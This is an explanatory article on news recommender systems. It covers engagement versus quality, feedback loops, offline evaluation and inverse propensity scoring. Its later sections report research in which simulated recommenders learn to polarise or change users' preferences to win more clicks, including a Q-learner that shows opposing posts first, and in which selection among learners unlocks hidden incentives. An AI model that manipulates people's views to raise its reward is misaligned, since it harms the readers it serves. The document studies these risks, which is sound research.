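Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) give some reason to doubt that a feed without engagement-based ranking would avoid the problem. For *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, they collected nearly 11 million posts, mostly from January 2024, that linked to news sites. The posts came from X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn. Each news site's quality score was based on ratings from fact-checkers, journalists and academics.

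On all seven platforms, a person's links to lower-quality sites received more likes and reshares on average than their links to higher-quality ones. The difference between the lowest and highest quality was about 7 per cent. Because the researchers compared posts by the same person, differences in follower counts or writing skill between people cannot explain the result.

The relationship was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order. Mosleh and colleagues suggest that the reason may be people's own preferences, perhaps for novel, negative or moralising stories. A recommender trained on such engagement could learn to favour low-quality sources even if no engineer intended it.

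The seven per cent advantage is modest. High-quality news still received far more engagement in total because people posted much more of it. The advantage also came more from low engagement with well-known outlets, such as The New York Times and Reuters, than from unusually high engagement with the worst sites. Many people may have already seen the well-known outlets' stories elsewhere.

On X, the only platform with view counts, lower-quality links also got more views, but the link between quality and views was only a fifth as strong as the link between quality and engagement, so the extra likes and reshares didn't bring a matching increase in views. The study measured the quality of whole sites rather than individual articles, and it had no data from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or YouTube.

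### Replies to posts that clash with people's values

A more recent study, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compares X's feed with what people care about in general. It surveyed 715 users in the United States using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which range from humility to hedonism, according to Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*. The researchers scored the posts in each person's For You and Following feeds for the same values. Posts that clashed with a person's values were more likely to gain prominence in the For You feed than posts that matched them.

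Replies seem to be the main cause. Slashdot's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* reports that replies made up only 6.8 per cent of interactions. But people tended to reply to posts they objected to, and the ranking appeared to learn most from replies. X's August 2026 weights make this plausible. If all the other interactions were likes and the model's predictions matched people's behaviour, replies would supply about 42 per cent of the total score. The real mix is more complicated, and X may have used different weights during the study.

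The researchers write in Fast Company Middle East that the effect was more than four times as strong for Democrats as for Republicans, which they attribute to Democrats objecting more to the posts they reply to. In Stuff, they write that the feed was most likely to amplify posts about tradition, following rules and keeping society safe.

A conflict between a post and a reader's values is weaker evidence of harm than the reader saying they did not want to see the post. People may have good reasons to read and answer posts they disagree with, and news about a hostile government or a rival party will often conflict with a reader's values. Michael Bernstein, the study's senior author, argues in Stanford University's account that feeds should neither favour confrontation nor show people only what they agree with. The mismatch alone does not show whether anyone's attitudes change as a result.

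### What clicks get right

Engagement data is plentiful and quick to record, and it can show what people want to read more accurately than a survey. Someone may tell a newspaper that they want more foreign affairs and then happily read about football every evening. If the newspaper followed the survey alone, it would recommend what this person wishes they read, and they might never open the app.

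Readers often do value the articles they click on. In the model of inconsistent preferences, engagement is a good guide to value when impulse plays no part and better content keeps people interested for longer. The Twitter audit found that users slightly preferred the engagement-based selection overall, so a publisher that ignored engagement altogether could easily make its recommendations worse.

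Stated preferences are also biased. The simulated feed moved towards agreeable politics because people were asked what they wanted to see, and many would rather not see their political opponents. Most readers could be glad to have read a false story that flatters them, while very few might be glad to have read an accurate report of wrongdoing in their own party. Whether readers are glad to have read an article is a better proxy for being well informed than whether they clicked on it, but it's still a proxy.

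The practical obstacle is getting enough answers. A handful would be enough to show that 80 per cent of article A's readers are glad and only 20 per cent of B's, but most differences are smaller. To distinguish reliably between 50 and 55 per cent, a publisher would need roughly 1,560 answers for each article. If one reader in a hundred responds, each article would need 156,000 clicks, and it may be out of date the next day. The publisher could pool answers from similar articles, but it might then miss what was misleading about one particular headline.

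## Learning and testing on clicks the system itself produced

Clicks are far easier to collect than survey answers, but a recommender can collect them only on the articles it shows. For each visit to its front page, Yahoo logged the visitor's details, the article on display and whether the visitor clicked, but not how the visitor would have responded to any other available article. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, call such records "partial-label" data.

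Suppose a news app covers local courts and local schools, and readers click on 10 per cent of the articles they see on either topic. The app shows each topic 100 times, and by chance courts get 12 clicks and schools get 8. (A gap of at least four clicks would occur by chance about 40 per cent of the time.) The app then shows only the topic with the higher CTR. The next 1,000 showings all go to courts and get about 100 clicks, so the estimate for courts falls from 12 per cent to 10.2, close to the true rate. The estimate for schools stays at 8 per cent because the app never shows the topic again, so courts will stay ahead however long the app runs.

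The log now holds 112 clicks on courts and 8 on schools. Anyone who counted only clicks would conclude that readers preferred courts by 14 to 1. Collaborative filtering trained on this log would find many readers who share an interest in courts and hardly any who share an interest in schools.

This is a feedback loop: the system's choices shape the data it learns from. Exploration would break the loop by showing stories about schools more often. Readers' tastes never change in this example, but the data misrepresents them. *Taming the Dynamics of Recommender Systems* (Deffayet, 2024) separates this problem from a second one, in which recommendations change how people behave, for instance by boring them with repetition.

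### How retraining can make readers' choices more alike

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, used a simulation to study what happens when a system keeps retraining on clicks it has influenced. They created 100 users with fixed tastes. Ten new items arrived at every step, and every user chose exactly one item per step, never the same one twice. Users knew, on average, 98 per cent of an item's value to them, but they also favoured items near the top of the list. Each user picked the item with the highest

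n^(−0.8) × known value

where n is the item's position. A user would choose the item in tenth place over the one in first place only if it was worth at least 6.3 times as much. The order of the list therefore had a strong effect, even though users knew very well what they liked.

The researchers compared four common methods (popularity ranking, matching by content, following a user's social network, and matrix factorisation) with random recommendations and with an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true preferences. They paired each user with the one the system considered most similar, then measured how far each pair's choices overlapped, using the same Jaccard similarity as Google's MinHash. Similar people should make some of the same choices, so the researchers counted only overlap beyond the ideal recommender's level as a distortion.

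When a system trained only once, the extra overlap between users was mild and soon disappeared. When it retrained at every step, all four methods pushed overlap above the ideal level, and it kept growing without a matching gain in value to users. Comparing randomly paired users gave a similar result. Popularity ranking made people most alike, and matching by content had the smallest effect. Users who got less value generally became more like their nearest neighbours. Chaney and colleagues suggest this may happen to people whose tastes the model represents poorly.

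The simulation shows that retraining can have this effect even if nobody's tastes change. It is much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be on a real news site, because simulated users can't leave, they must choose something at every step, and the simulation assumes that top positions strongly influence their choices. Overlap can also be justified in news, as when an editor makes readers' choices more alike by putting an election result at the top of everyone's page. In preliminary work, the researchers also tried weighting the clicks to allow for the system's influence, and found that this could reduce the overlap and increase the value to users at the same time.

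### When interest itself runs to an extreme

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, analyse the second problem, where recommendations change the reader. What runs to an extreme in their model is the person's actual interest in a topic, rather than the system's estimate of it. In the simplest version, each showing changes that interest by a fixed rule:

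next interest = (1 + k) × current interest + b

If b is 0, an interest of 1 grows to 6.7 after 20 showings when k is 0.1 and shrinks to 0.12 when k is −0.1. The researchers also prove that, with chance included, interest will eventually pass any limit if a strong interest tends to grow stronger and a weak one weaker each time the system shows the topic. A reader who tires of a subject doesn't meet this condition, and no recommender in the model could push that reader's interest past every limit.

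When a reader's interests are prone to narrowing, the recommender affects how fast they narrow. Jiang and colleagues simulated a user who saw five items at a time from a pool of 100, over 5,000 steps. Each time the user clicked or passed over an item, their interest in it changed by up to 0.01. Every recommender except a random one quickly narrowed both its choices and the user's strongest interests to about five items.

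A recommender given the user's exact interests drove those interests to extremes faster than bandits that had to learn them. Adding a little randomness to this recommender sped up the drift further, because it happened to show items whose appeal grew faster with exposure. Larger amounts slowed the drift. Exploration can therefore correct the mistake about courts and schools and still, in some conditions, speed up changes in the reader's interests.

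The best protection in the model is a steady supply of new items, which keeps the system from showing any one of them indefinitely. When the pool of items grew steadily, the bandits stopped driving interests to extremes, but the perfectly informed recommenders still did. News sites have such a supply, since most articles are stale within days, but it would protect readers only if they became attached to particular stories rather than to subjects. An item in the model can also be a whole category, and categories such as crime and politics don't go out of date.

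The model covers a single person and treats items as unrelated. Jiang and colleagues also point out that nobody can observe interests directly, so testing the theory would require a good proxy. The theorems describe what follows if exposure reinforces interest, but they don't show that it does.

The evidence that recommenders trap people in "filter bubbles" is mixed. According to the literature review by Jiang and colleagues, a study of the film site MovieLens found that both recommendations and users' choices narrowed over time, but three studies of online news, published between 2016 and 2018, found evidence against such narrowing. A study of Facebook found that people's own choices mattered more than the algorithm. Another study linked online services both to greater polarisation and to more contact with the side people liked less. The 2023 Twitter audit found that ranking by engagement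 showed users more tweets from their political opponents than a chronological feed did. Some systems may well narrow what some people see, but these findings don't support the claim that personalisation generally cuts readers off from other views.

### How a sleep campaign increased late-night viewing

A large randomised experiment offers better evidence of a feedback loop in a working system, although the platform carried short videos rather than news articles. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a Chinese platform with more than 400 million daily users. In spring 2022, the platform ran a campaign of about a week with 28 celebrities, who urged viewers in short videos to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a constant to these videos' ranking scores for a random 10 per cent of users, and stopped the boost for each user as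 soon as one of the videos appeared in their feed. The boost therefore changed at most one video per person, in a feed of about 400 videos a day.

The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18.5 per cent of the first group received a sleep reminder, compared with 2.3 per cent of the second. The first group then used the app 14.75 per cent more between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18 per cent more overall. These averages include the large majority who never received a reminder. If the reminders account for the whole difference, they raised late-night use by 93 per cent among people who received one because of the boost.

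After the campaign ended, total use stayed 0.8 to 1.0 per cent higher for six weeks before the difference faded, and late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher in the eighth week.

Luo and colleagues explain this as "forced exploration". In their account, the system had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity entertainment and seldom showed them any, so it collected too few responses to correct the estimate. The campaign showed these users a celebrity video, their responses became training data, and the system changed its recommendations. The change lasted after the boost ended. The campaign had supplied the missing responses, as another 100 showings would for schools in the earlier example. The feed became better at finding videos people would watch, and people watched more of them during the hours when the campaign's celebrities were urging them to sleep.

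The make-up of the feed offers some support. The categories that gained most tended to be those that celebrity fans had already been seeing. The share of gaming videos rose by 3.9 per cent and stayed at that level. Current affairs lost 1.8 per cent of its share during the campaign and 1.3 per cent over the next eight weeks, but people were watching so much more that the feed still delivered slightly more of these videos in total. Live-stream viewing, which this recommender doesn't control, did not change, so it is less likely that the celebrities had simply made people fonder of the platform.

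The rise in use is better established than its cause. Luo and colleagues inferred what the system had learned from the videos it served, without examining the model itself. In the eight weeks after the campaign, celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6 per cent in share, much less than gaming, which is odd if the system had mainly discovered an interest in celebrities. Perhaps some people got used to staying up and chose different videos at night, which would also shift the mix. The researchers argue that habit is not the main explanation, but concede that they can't fully exclude a change in how users felt about the platform. They also report larger shifts among people who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content, but these differences are too small to distinguish from chance.

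The same recommender also learned from both groups' clicks, so the campaign may have influenced what it recommended to the comparison group. If so, the true effect could be larger than the measured one. The study didn't measure sleep or whether people were happy with the extra viewing.

### The best rival in DRN's offline test came last with real readers

Engineers also use old logs to test new recommenders before readers see them. These offline tests are inexpensive and put no reader at risk, but their results can be wrong. For example, before DRN's month-long live trial, Zheng and colleagues compared it with five other recommenders on six months of recorded data, using the last two weeks for the test.

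| Method | CTR on recorded data | CTR with live readers |
|---|---|---|
| Wide & Deep | 0.1554 | 0.0052 |
| Factorisation machines | 0.1489 | 0.0072 |
| LinUCB | 0.1447 | 0.0075 |
| Logistic regression | 0.1262 | 0.0059 |
| HLinUCB | 0.1194 | 0.0085 |
| DRN, immediate reward only | 0.1587 | 0.0100 |
| DRN, full system | 0.1663 | 0.0113 |

Of the five rivals, Wide & Deep, a neural network that predicts clicks, performed best on recorded data and worst with live readers. HLinUCB, the bandit that learns hidden characteristics of articles, went from last to first. Wide & Deep's CTR was 30 per cent higher than HLinUCB's offline, but HLinUCB's was 63 per cent higher with live readers. Across all five, the rank correlation between offline and live results was −0.7, where 1 means the same order and −1 the exact reverse, so reversing the offline ranking would have predicted the live order better than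 using it unchanged.

The offline test correctly showed DRN ahead of the other methods. It did not show that rewarding reader activeness would reduce clicks in live use, because the reward made no difference to click-through rate on recorded data.

Several differences between the tests could have caused the reversal. The recorded data contained responses only to articles that an earlier recommender had shown, so each method was re-ranking that system's selection. In the live test, each method had to choose the articles itself. HLinUCB also recommends some articles because its estimates for them are uncertain. Offline, this exploration loses clicks and often yields no new information, because the log may hold no response to the chosen article. Zheng and colleagues raise this problem when discussing DRN's exploration.

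The researchers also removed most of the unclicked articles from the offline data, leaving about 11 for every click. Choosing at random would then have scored about 8 per cent, whereas live CTRs were around 1 per cent. This explains why the offline figures are so much higher, and it may have affected the order too. The offline test scored five recommendations per request, while the live test scored 20. Chance may also have affected the live results, because the groups were small. The published figures don't show how much each cause contributed.

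### Correcting for what the old system chose to show

Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) can make an offline test fairer by giving extra weight to responses that the old system made rare. The propensity is the probability with which the old policy showed an article to a particular reader. Over n logged visits,

estimated reward = (1/n) × Σ reward × (new policy's probability ÷ old policy's probability)

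where both probabilities refer to the article the reader actually saw.

Suppose the old policy showed article A with probability 0.9 and article B with probability 0.1. In 1,000 visits, A got 45 clicks from 900 showings and B got 8 from 100. An engineer wants to know whether to switch to B for everyone. A test that only counts recorded clicks would favour A, which has 45 of the 53. IPS weights each click on B by 1 ÷ 0.1, or 10, so the estimated click rate for always showing B is 8 × 10 ÷ 1,000, or 8 per cent. The estimate for always showing A is 5 per cent, so B is the better choice.

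Netflix uses IPS as its main offline test for choosing the artwork and video previews that advertise its programmes, according to *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026). The company explores on part of its traffic and logs the exact probability of each choice at the time. The replay test on Yahoo's front page used the same principle, with every article equally likely to be chosen. Li and colleagues later found that its estimates agreed well with live tests of several bandits. An offline test can therefore be accurate if the log contains enough random choices.

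IPS can't estimate the value of an article that the old policy never showed, because the propensity is zero. Very small propensities make its estimates noisy. If the old policy had shown B with probability 0.01, the log would contain about ten showings, and every click would add ten percentage points to the estimate. With a true CTR of 8 per cent, the estimate would be zero about 43 per cent of the time.

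Engineers often limit this variance by capping the weights, which adds some bias, as *Meta Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) explains. In the original example, a maximum weight of 5 would cut B's estimate from 8 per cent to 4 per cent, below A's 5 per cent, and the engineer would keep the worse article. Doubly robust estimation instead starts from a model's prediction of the reward and uses the weighted data to correct it. This can reduce the variance without adding bias, but the same paper notes that an improvement isn't guaranteed.

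Ranked lists make the problem much harder. There are 1,860,480 ways to fill five places in order from a pool of 20 articles, so the list that a new policy would choose may not appear in the log. *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (Iguchi and Kishimoto, 2026) describes methods that simplify the calculation by assuming that people read the list in a particular way, such as that a click on one article doesn't depend on the others. The resulting estimates have less variance, but they are biased if people read differently.

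### Why predicting the next click is a poor test of planning

An RL policy makes a series of choices, and IPS multiplies their weights together. If the old policy had a 0.1 probability of making each of the new policy's choices, a sequence of five has a weight of 100,000. A publisher would need a very large log to get a stable estimate.

Most researchers use an easier test. Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning-based Recommendation*, searched major conferences from January 2017 to October 2022 and found 24 papers that tested RL for sequences of recommendations on recorded data. Of these, 22 tested how well the system predicted the next item. For news, a researcher would hide the next article a reader clicked on, have the system rank the candidates, and score it higher the closer the hidden article was to the top.

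This test doesn't measure the benefit of planning. DRN might recommend a basketball story because it predicts that several more clicks will follow. If the log shows that the reader clicked on a thunderstorm alert instead, the test counts the recommendation as a mistake, even if the basketball story would have led to those clicks. Deffayet and colleagues cite experiments in which myopic systems matched or beat planning systems on this test. They argue that adding a delayed measure such as reading time wouldn't solve the problem, because the log still can't show how a different recommendation would have changed the rest of the session.

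The test also rewards imitation of the old recommender. A policy that finds better articles will often recommend different ones from those in the log, and score lower as a result. *On the Value of Bandit Feedback for Offline Recommender System Evaluation* (2019) makes a related distinction between predicting what someone will click next and predicting which system will do better once people see its recommendations.

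A high score on next-click prediction can conceal a serious fault. Deep Q-learning uses its own estimates of future value as training targets, so an overestimate for an article with little data can spread and grow. Suppose a system ranks the hidden article second out of 500, behind one whose value it has greatly overestimated. It would score very well, but a live site with room for one recommendation would show every reader in that situation the overestimated article.

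Live experiments avoid these faults, but few academic researchers have access to a news site's readers. A simulator can run whole sequences, though its results depend on its assumptions about people, as in the work of Chaney and colleagues. IPS remains an option for short sequences, but Deffayet and colleagues warn that training and testing a policy with the same weights can make it look optimal however badly it performs.

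### What MIND and EB-NeRD can and cannot show

Two public datasets, MIND from Microsoft News and the Danish EB-NeRD from Ekstra Bladet, are especially important in news research. van Drunen and Vrijenhoek (2025) counted 171 papers from 2022 to 2024 that built and tested a news recommendation model. MIND appeared in 98 of them. EB-NeRD appeared in nine, but it came out only in 2024.

Both datasets list the articles a reader saw but didn't click, as well as the ones they clicked, so they are good for comparing how well models separate the two. EB-NeRD also records reading time and scroll depth, so researchers can check whether a model that predicts clicks can also predict which articles people go on to read.

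Neither dataset gives the site's probability of choosing each article, so a researcher who wants to use IPS has to guess these propensities. Neither can show how a reader would have responded to an article that wasn't on the screen. EB-NeRD follows readers for six weeks, so it can show who came back under the choices Ekstra Bladet made, but not whether a different policy would have brought more people back.

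A model may score well partly because it resembles the system that produced the data. Chaney and colleagues warn that recommenders based on collaborative filtering will probably do better on MovieLens because MovieLens itself uses collaborative filtering. MIND could have a similar bias, since it comes from a site run entirely by algorithms.

The datasets are also of limited use for work on political diversity. To show readers several viewpoints, a recommender needs data on which viewpoints each article contains. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek report that no off-the-shelf software can identify them reliably, and labelling articles by hand is slow and expensive. Technical papers therefore mostly measure diversity by ILS, under which a list can score as diverse because it covers both football and tax, even if every tax article takes the same side.

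Publishers rarely use a model trained on MIND directly, because page layout affects what people click on and each site needs its own data. Public datasets like MIND instead influence which algorithms publishers choose. During the 2022 Danish election, for example, Ekstra Bladet ran two recommenders trained on its own readers' behaviour, using algorithms that researchers had developed and evaluated on public data. When Microsoft released MIND, it launched a competition to beat its own algorithms and scored entries on how well they ranked articles by likelihood of a click.

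## When changing the reader pays: the incentive and its limits

A feedback loop can change readers by accident, but an RL system that counts later clicks may also get more reward by changing them, because a reader with different tastes may click more often. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, warns about this effect on social media in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argues that the best way to maximise clicks is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they already like. He believes the algorithms push people towards extremes because people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

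A recommender can get more clicks from a reader with predictable preferences because it chooses what to show. Suppose one reader clicks on 20 per cent of politics articles and 20 per cent of sports articles, while another clicks on 35 per cent of politics articles and 5 per cent of sports articles. Their average interest is the same, but the recommender can get 35 clicks per 100 articles from the second reader by showing only politics, and only 20 from the first whatever it shows. Changing the first reader's preferences to match the second's would raise clicks by 75 per cent without increasing that reader's overall interest in the news.

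A recommender will learn to change its readers only if its recommendations can change what they want, the changed readers click more, the objective counts those later clicks, and the system can detect the connection in noisy data. In 2021 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum quoted Russell's passage and asked for evidence in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*. The contributor accepted that a sophisticated enough system would behave this way but doubted that current ones did, because noise and the much larger gain from showing people what they already like would swamp any gain from changing them. The post also distinguishes changing people's preferences from informing them. Someone who discovers a new YouTube channel may click on its later videos even though their preferences haven't changed.

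Noise is less of an obstacle for a large platform. A system needs about 9,500 observations at each rate to reliably tell a click rate of 42 per cent from one of 40. One reader can't supply that many, but a platform can pool data from millions of readers. The point about existing tastes is stronger. If matching articles to a reader's present tastes raises the chance of a click from 15 to 40 per cent, and changing the reader would add only two more points, the system has much more to gain from matching, and changing the reader matters only once those gains have run out.

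### How selection can undo short-sightedness

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) generalizes Russell's concern. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs caused by its own outputs. A news recommender can cause it by changing what individual readers want, or by changing who the readers are, as when inflammatory articles attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away. Such shifts can be good, as when a collision alarm changes its own data by preventing crashes.

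The obvious precaution is to make the recommender myopic, so that it optimizes only for immediate reward. It could still gain reward over time by changing its readers, but it behaves as though it could not. Krueger and colleagues call this a hidden incentive, and their main finding is that a second layer of selection can lead the recommender to act on it.

They tested this with a game in which a learner either cooperates or defects each round. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in that round and raises its score in the next round by a full point, so constant cooperation earns 0 per round and constant defection earns −0.5. A learner that counts only the current round should always defect, and when the researchers trained learners without selecting among them, the learners almost always defected. The researchers then trained populations of learners, regularly replacing the worst fifth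 with copies of the best fifth. In large populations with frequent replacement, the learners often came to cooperate, although each one's own training counted only the current round.

This happens because a learner that has been cooperating starts each round with the extra point from its previous choice, so it looks successful at selection time and gets copied. Q-learning, a common algorithm, failed the test even without outer selection. With a discount factor of zero, it cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its last choice, so its estimates wrongly attributed the benefit of the previous choice to the current one.

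A publisher's live tests could have the same effect, although the experiments did not include any. Suppose two myopic models compete for three months. Model A gets 100 clicks per reader every month. Model B gradually narrows its readers' interests and gets 98, then 104, then 110. Model A wins a one-month test, but Model B wins a three-month test by 312 clicks per reader to 300. If the publisher keeps the winner, makes new variants of it and tests again, it may end up with a model that gets more clicks by changing its readers, even though no one planned this and every model is myopic.

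The pressure from live tests is probably much weaker than in the game, because publishers compare a few variants at a time rather than a large population. It also depends on each reader staying with the same model. If the publisher moved readers between A and B every day, A would also benefit from the changes B caused. Krueger and colleagues propose a similar remedy, context swapping, which rotates learners through different copies of the environment. In the game, it removed most of the unwanted cooperation.

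It did not work well in the simulated news service. Each model predicts which topic a reader will click and puts an article on that topic at the top. Seeing a topic always increases the reader's interest in it, and readers who like the top article become more likely to return. With selection among 20 models, accuracy improved faster, and readers' interests changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of reader.

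Selection caused extra change only among models that were more than about 60 per cent accurate, and it reduced the change among weaker models. This fits the objection that a recommender at first gains more from matching people's existing tastes than from changing them, but suggests that the objection applies less as recommenders improve.

### User tampering in a causal diagram

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, examine recommenders that plan ahead, as DRN does. They begin with two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The recommender has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics next. A diagram of the system therefore needs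 a variable for the reader's opinions and interests, which the recommender can't observe. It then contains two kinds of path from a recommendation to a reward:

- recommendation → recorded clicks → reward
- recommendation → reader's opinions → later clicks → reward

Designers want the system to use the upper path, by finding articles the reader will like. The lower path may give it an incentive to change the reader.

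Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering learnable if recommendations can affect a reader's opinions and some such effect would increase the system's expected reward. They say a system exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation than the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on opinions.

The definition of exploitation is precise, but nobody can apply it directly to a live service, because that would mean training a copy of the recommender on people whom articles never influence. The definition also covers more than manipulation. For example, a system exploits tampering if it shows someone an introduction to chess because people who read it tend to develop a lasting interest in the game, even if those readers are grateful.

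### A simulated recommender that polarised its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small simulation to test whether an RL system would exploit tampering. A recommender shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It receives a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.999. The five types of user differ in their initial chances of clicking on each kind of post. A strongly left-wing user has a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on either of the others. A moderate left-winger starts at 30, 25 and 10 per cent for left, centre and right, and a centrist at 20, 40 and 20. The two right-wing types mirror the left-wing ones.

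The researchers also built in a polarising effect. Each time a partisan user sees a post from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on posts from their own side is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, with the chance capped at 75 per cent. They based this on a 2018 experiment by Christopher Bail and colleagues, which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

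The learner used basic Q-learning and developed a strategy with three phases. For left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the session showing centrist and left-wing posts to identify their politics. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing posts, which those users rarely clicked. In the second half it showed left-wing posts, which they now clicked more often than before. It treated right-wing users the same way with the sides reversed. It showed centrists, whom it could not polarise, posts that suited their original tastes. The strategy also appeared with four kinds of user absent from training, and retraining produced a similar policy each time.

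Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learner with a crude rule that chooses sources at random for ten posts and then sticks with whichever has earned the most clicks per post. The rule earned a similar reward. They find this worrying because the learner kept arriving at the harmful strategy even though a safer one earned almost the same reward. An operator would also have given up little reward by using the crude rule, at least in this simulation.

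Kasirzadeh and Evans chose basic Q-learning because, unlike the deep networks that large services use, it provably converges on the best policy. The experiment therefore shows that polarising users is a good strategy in this environment, but not that a deep network would find it among millions of articles.

A recommender could also change people because its owner wants it to. Matthew Sparr's master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), extends the idea to systems with rewards designed to encourage manipulation. Its simulated recommenders include one meant to polarise users and one meant to depolarise them. Sparr presents this as a future risk and does not claim that anyone is doing it or that current technology would allow it.

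### How much the future has to count

An invented example, which is not from Kasirzadeh and Evans, shows when polarising a reader pays. The reader clicks on agreeable posts 40 per cent of the time and on opposing posts 10 per cent of the time. Each opposing post raises the first figure by 5 per cent of its current value, so it goes from 40 to 42 per cent, then to 44.1. Over 30 posts, the expected clicks are:

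- 30 agreeable posts: 30 × 0.40 = 12
- 10 opposing posts, then 20 agreeable ones: 10 × 0.10 + 20 × 0.40 × 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 14

The reader ends up clicking on 65 per cent of agreeable posts. The crude rule from the simulation would get about 11.5 clicks here if it always identified the reader's side correctly. Polarising the reader therefore has a modest advantage, and a learner that first had to infer the reader's side would lose some of it.

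The strategy works only if later clicks count for nearly as much as current ones. Suppose the posts never end and the system discounts future clicks by a factor of γ per post. Showing one opposing post costs 0.30 clicks now and adds 0.02 to the expected clicks on every agreeable post that follows. It pays if

0.02 × (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) > 0.30

The sum in brackets equals γ / (1 − γ), which has to exceed 15, so the discount factor γ must be above 15/16, or about 0.94. A run of opposing posts doesn't lower this threshold, and a run of ten raises it slightly.

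The simulation's 0.999 is well above the threshold, and the 0.4 that Zheng and colleagues used for DRN is far below it. With a factor of 0.4, the later clicks are worth only 0.013 in total, against a cost of 0.30. A single opposing post would have to raise the reader's click rate from 40 per cent to more than 85 per cent to be worth showing. (The comparison is rough, because DRN applies its discount to each request for a list of articles rather than to each article.)

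But a low discount factor rules out only changes that lose many clicks at first. Suppose a post about a long-running political quarrel gets clicks 39 per cent of the time and also adds 0.02 to the expected clicks on every later post. Showing it instead of an agreeable post loses 0.01 expected clicks immediately, so it increases the discounted total at any discount factor above one third, including DRN's. A planner like DRN therefore has little incentive to annoy readers now in order to polarise them later, but it can still favour stories that lead to more clicks, as in the Kobe Bryant example.

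### Why neither long nor short horizons are safe

Some deployed RL recommenders look further ahead than DRN. Kuaishou, the company behind OneRec, has used RL to bring people back to its video app, a reward that arrives only after many interactions. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) reports that the method increased retention and the number of daily users, and that the company had fully launched it. Higher retention doesn't show that the recommender changed anyone's tastes, because people also return to a service that gives them better videos. But the system does look far enough ahead that changing users' tastes could increase its reward.

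Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, identify three effects of lengthening the horizon. It makes slower forms of influence possible, gives the system time to make up for what it loses by influencing someone, and exposes long-term downsides that a myopic system would ignore.

Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one gives the system a reward of −100 but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that gives a reward of 100. Over two steps, the rewards add up to zero. Over three or more, the system's best policy is to convert him, because the objective scores each recommendation by Bob's preferences at the time. They argue that RL recommenders implicitly use this objective, since each click reflects what the person wants at that moment.

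They also prove a more general result for a simple setting in which the system can change a person's preferences once, irreversibly. If the best average reward after the change exceeds the best average without it by any fixed margin, changing the person becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough. In the polarisation example, the margin is only 0.02 clicks per post, but without discounting, any session of 17 posts or more is long enough to recover the clicks lost by showing a single opposing post.

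Clickbait follows the opposite pattern, because its harm comes later. In another of the paper's examples, only a myopic system recommends it. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Shortening the horizon therefore removes some harmful incentives and restores others, and which matters more will depend on the service.

### How far the simulations assume their results

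The most important objection to these simulations is that they all have the harmful effect built in. Krueger and colleagues simulated a service in which readers' interest in a topic always grows when they see it. Kasirzadeh and Evans made opposing posts polarising, and they concede that their environment is highly abstract. The same learner would have had no reason to show opposing posts if those posts had made partisan users less eager to click on their own side's posts. As with the model by Jiang and colleagues, only studies of real readers can show whether people respond as assumed.

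The response also depends on what readers do about it. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models opinion on an issue as a number from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour). If a reader clicks on everything the system recommends, their opinion eventually settles at

η × original opinion + (1 − η) × recommended position

where η measures how strongly the reader holds on to the original opinion. If η is 0.6, someone who starts at −1 and sees only articles at 1 ends up at −0.2. But someone who gradually uses the service less returns to −1. A system that pushes this reader too hard loses both the influence and the clicks.

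*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) concludes that readers who try to steer an engagement algorithm through their clicks can teach it what they really want if they look far enough ahead. Otherwise, the algorithm's objective ends up shaping them.

A recommender can also change people's tastes without any incentive to do so. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2024) analyses a contextual bandit that assumes tastes are fixed, when they actually move towards whatever it recommends. Under some conditions, the bandit still learns what the population likes. But bandits that explore less and rely more on their current estimates can polarise people's tastes. A publisher that found its readers polarised would therefore not know whether its recommender had learned to change their tastes because this increased its reward,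 or had changed them as a side effect. Removing the incentive would help only in the first case.

### Estimating the change before launch

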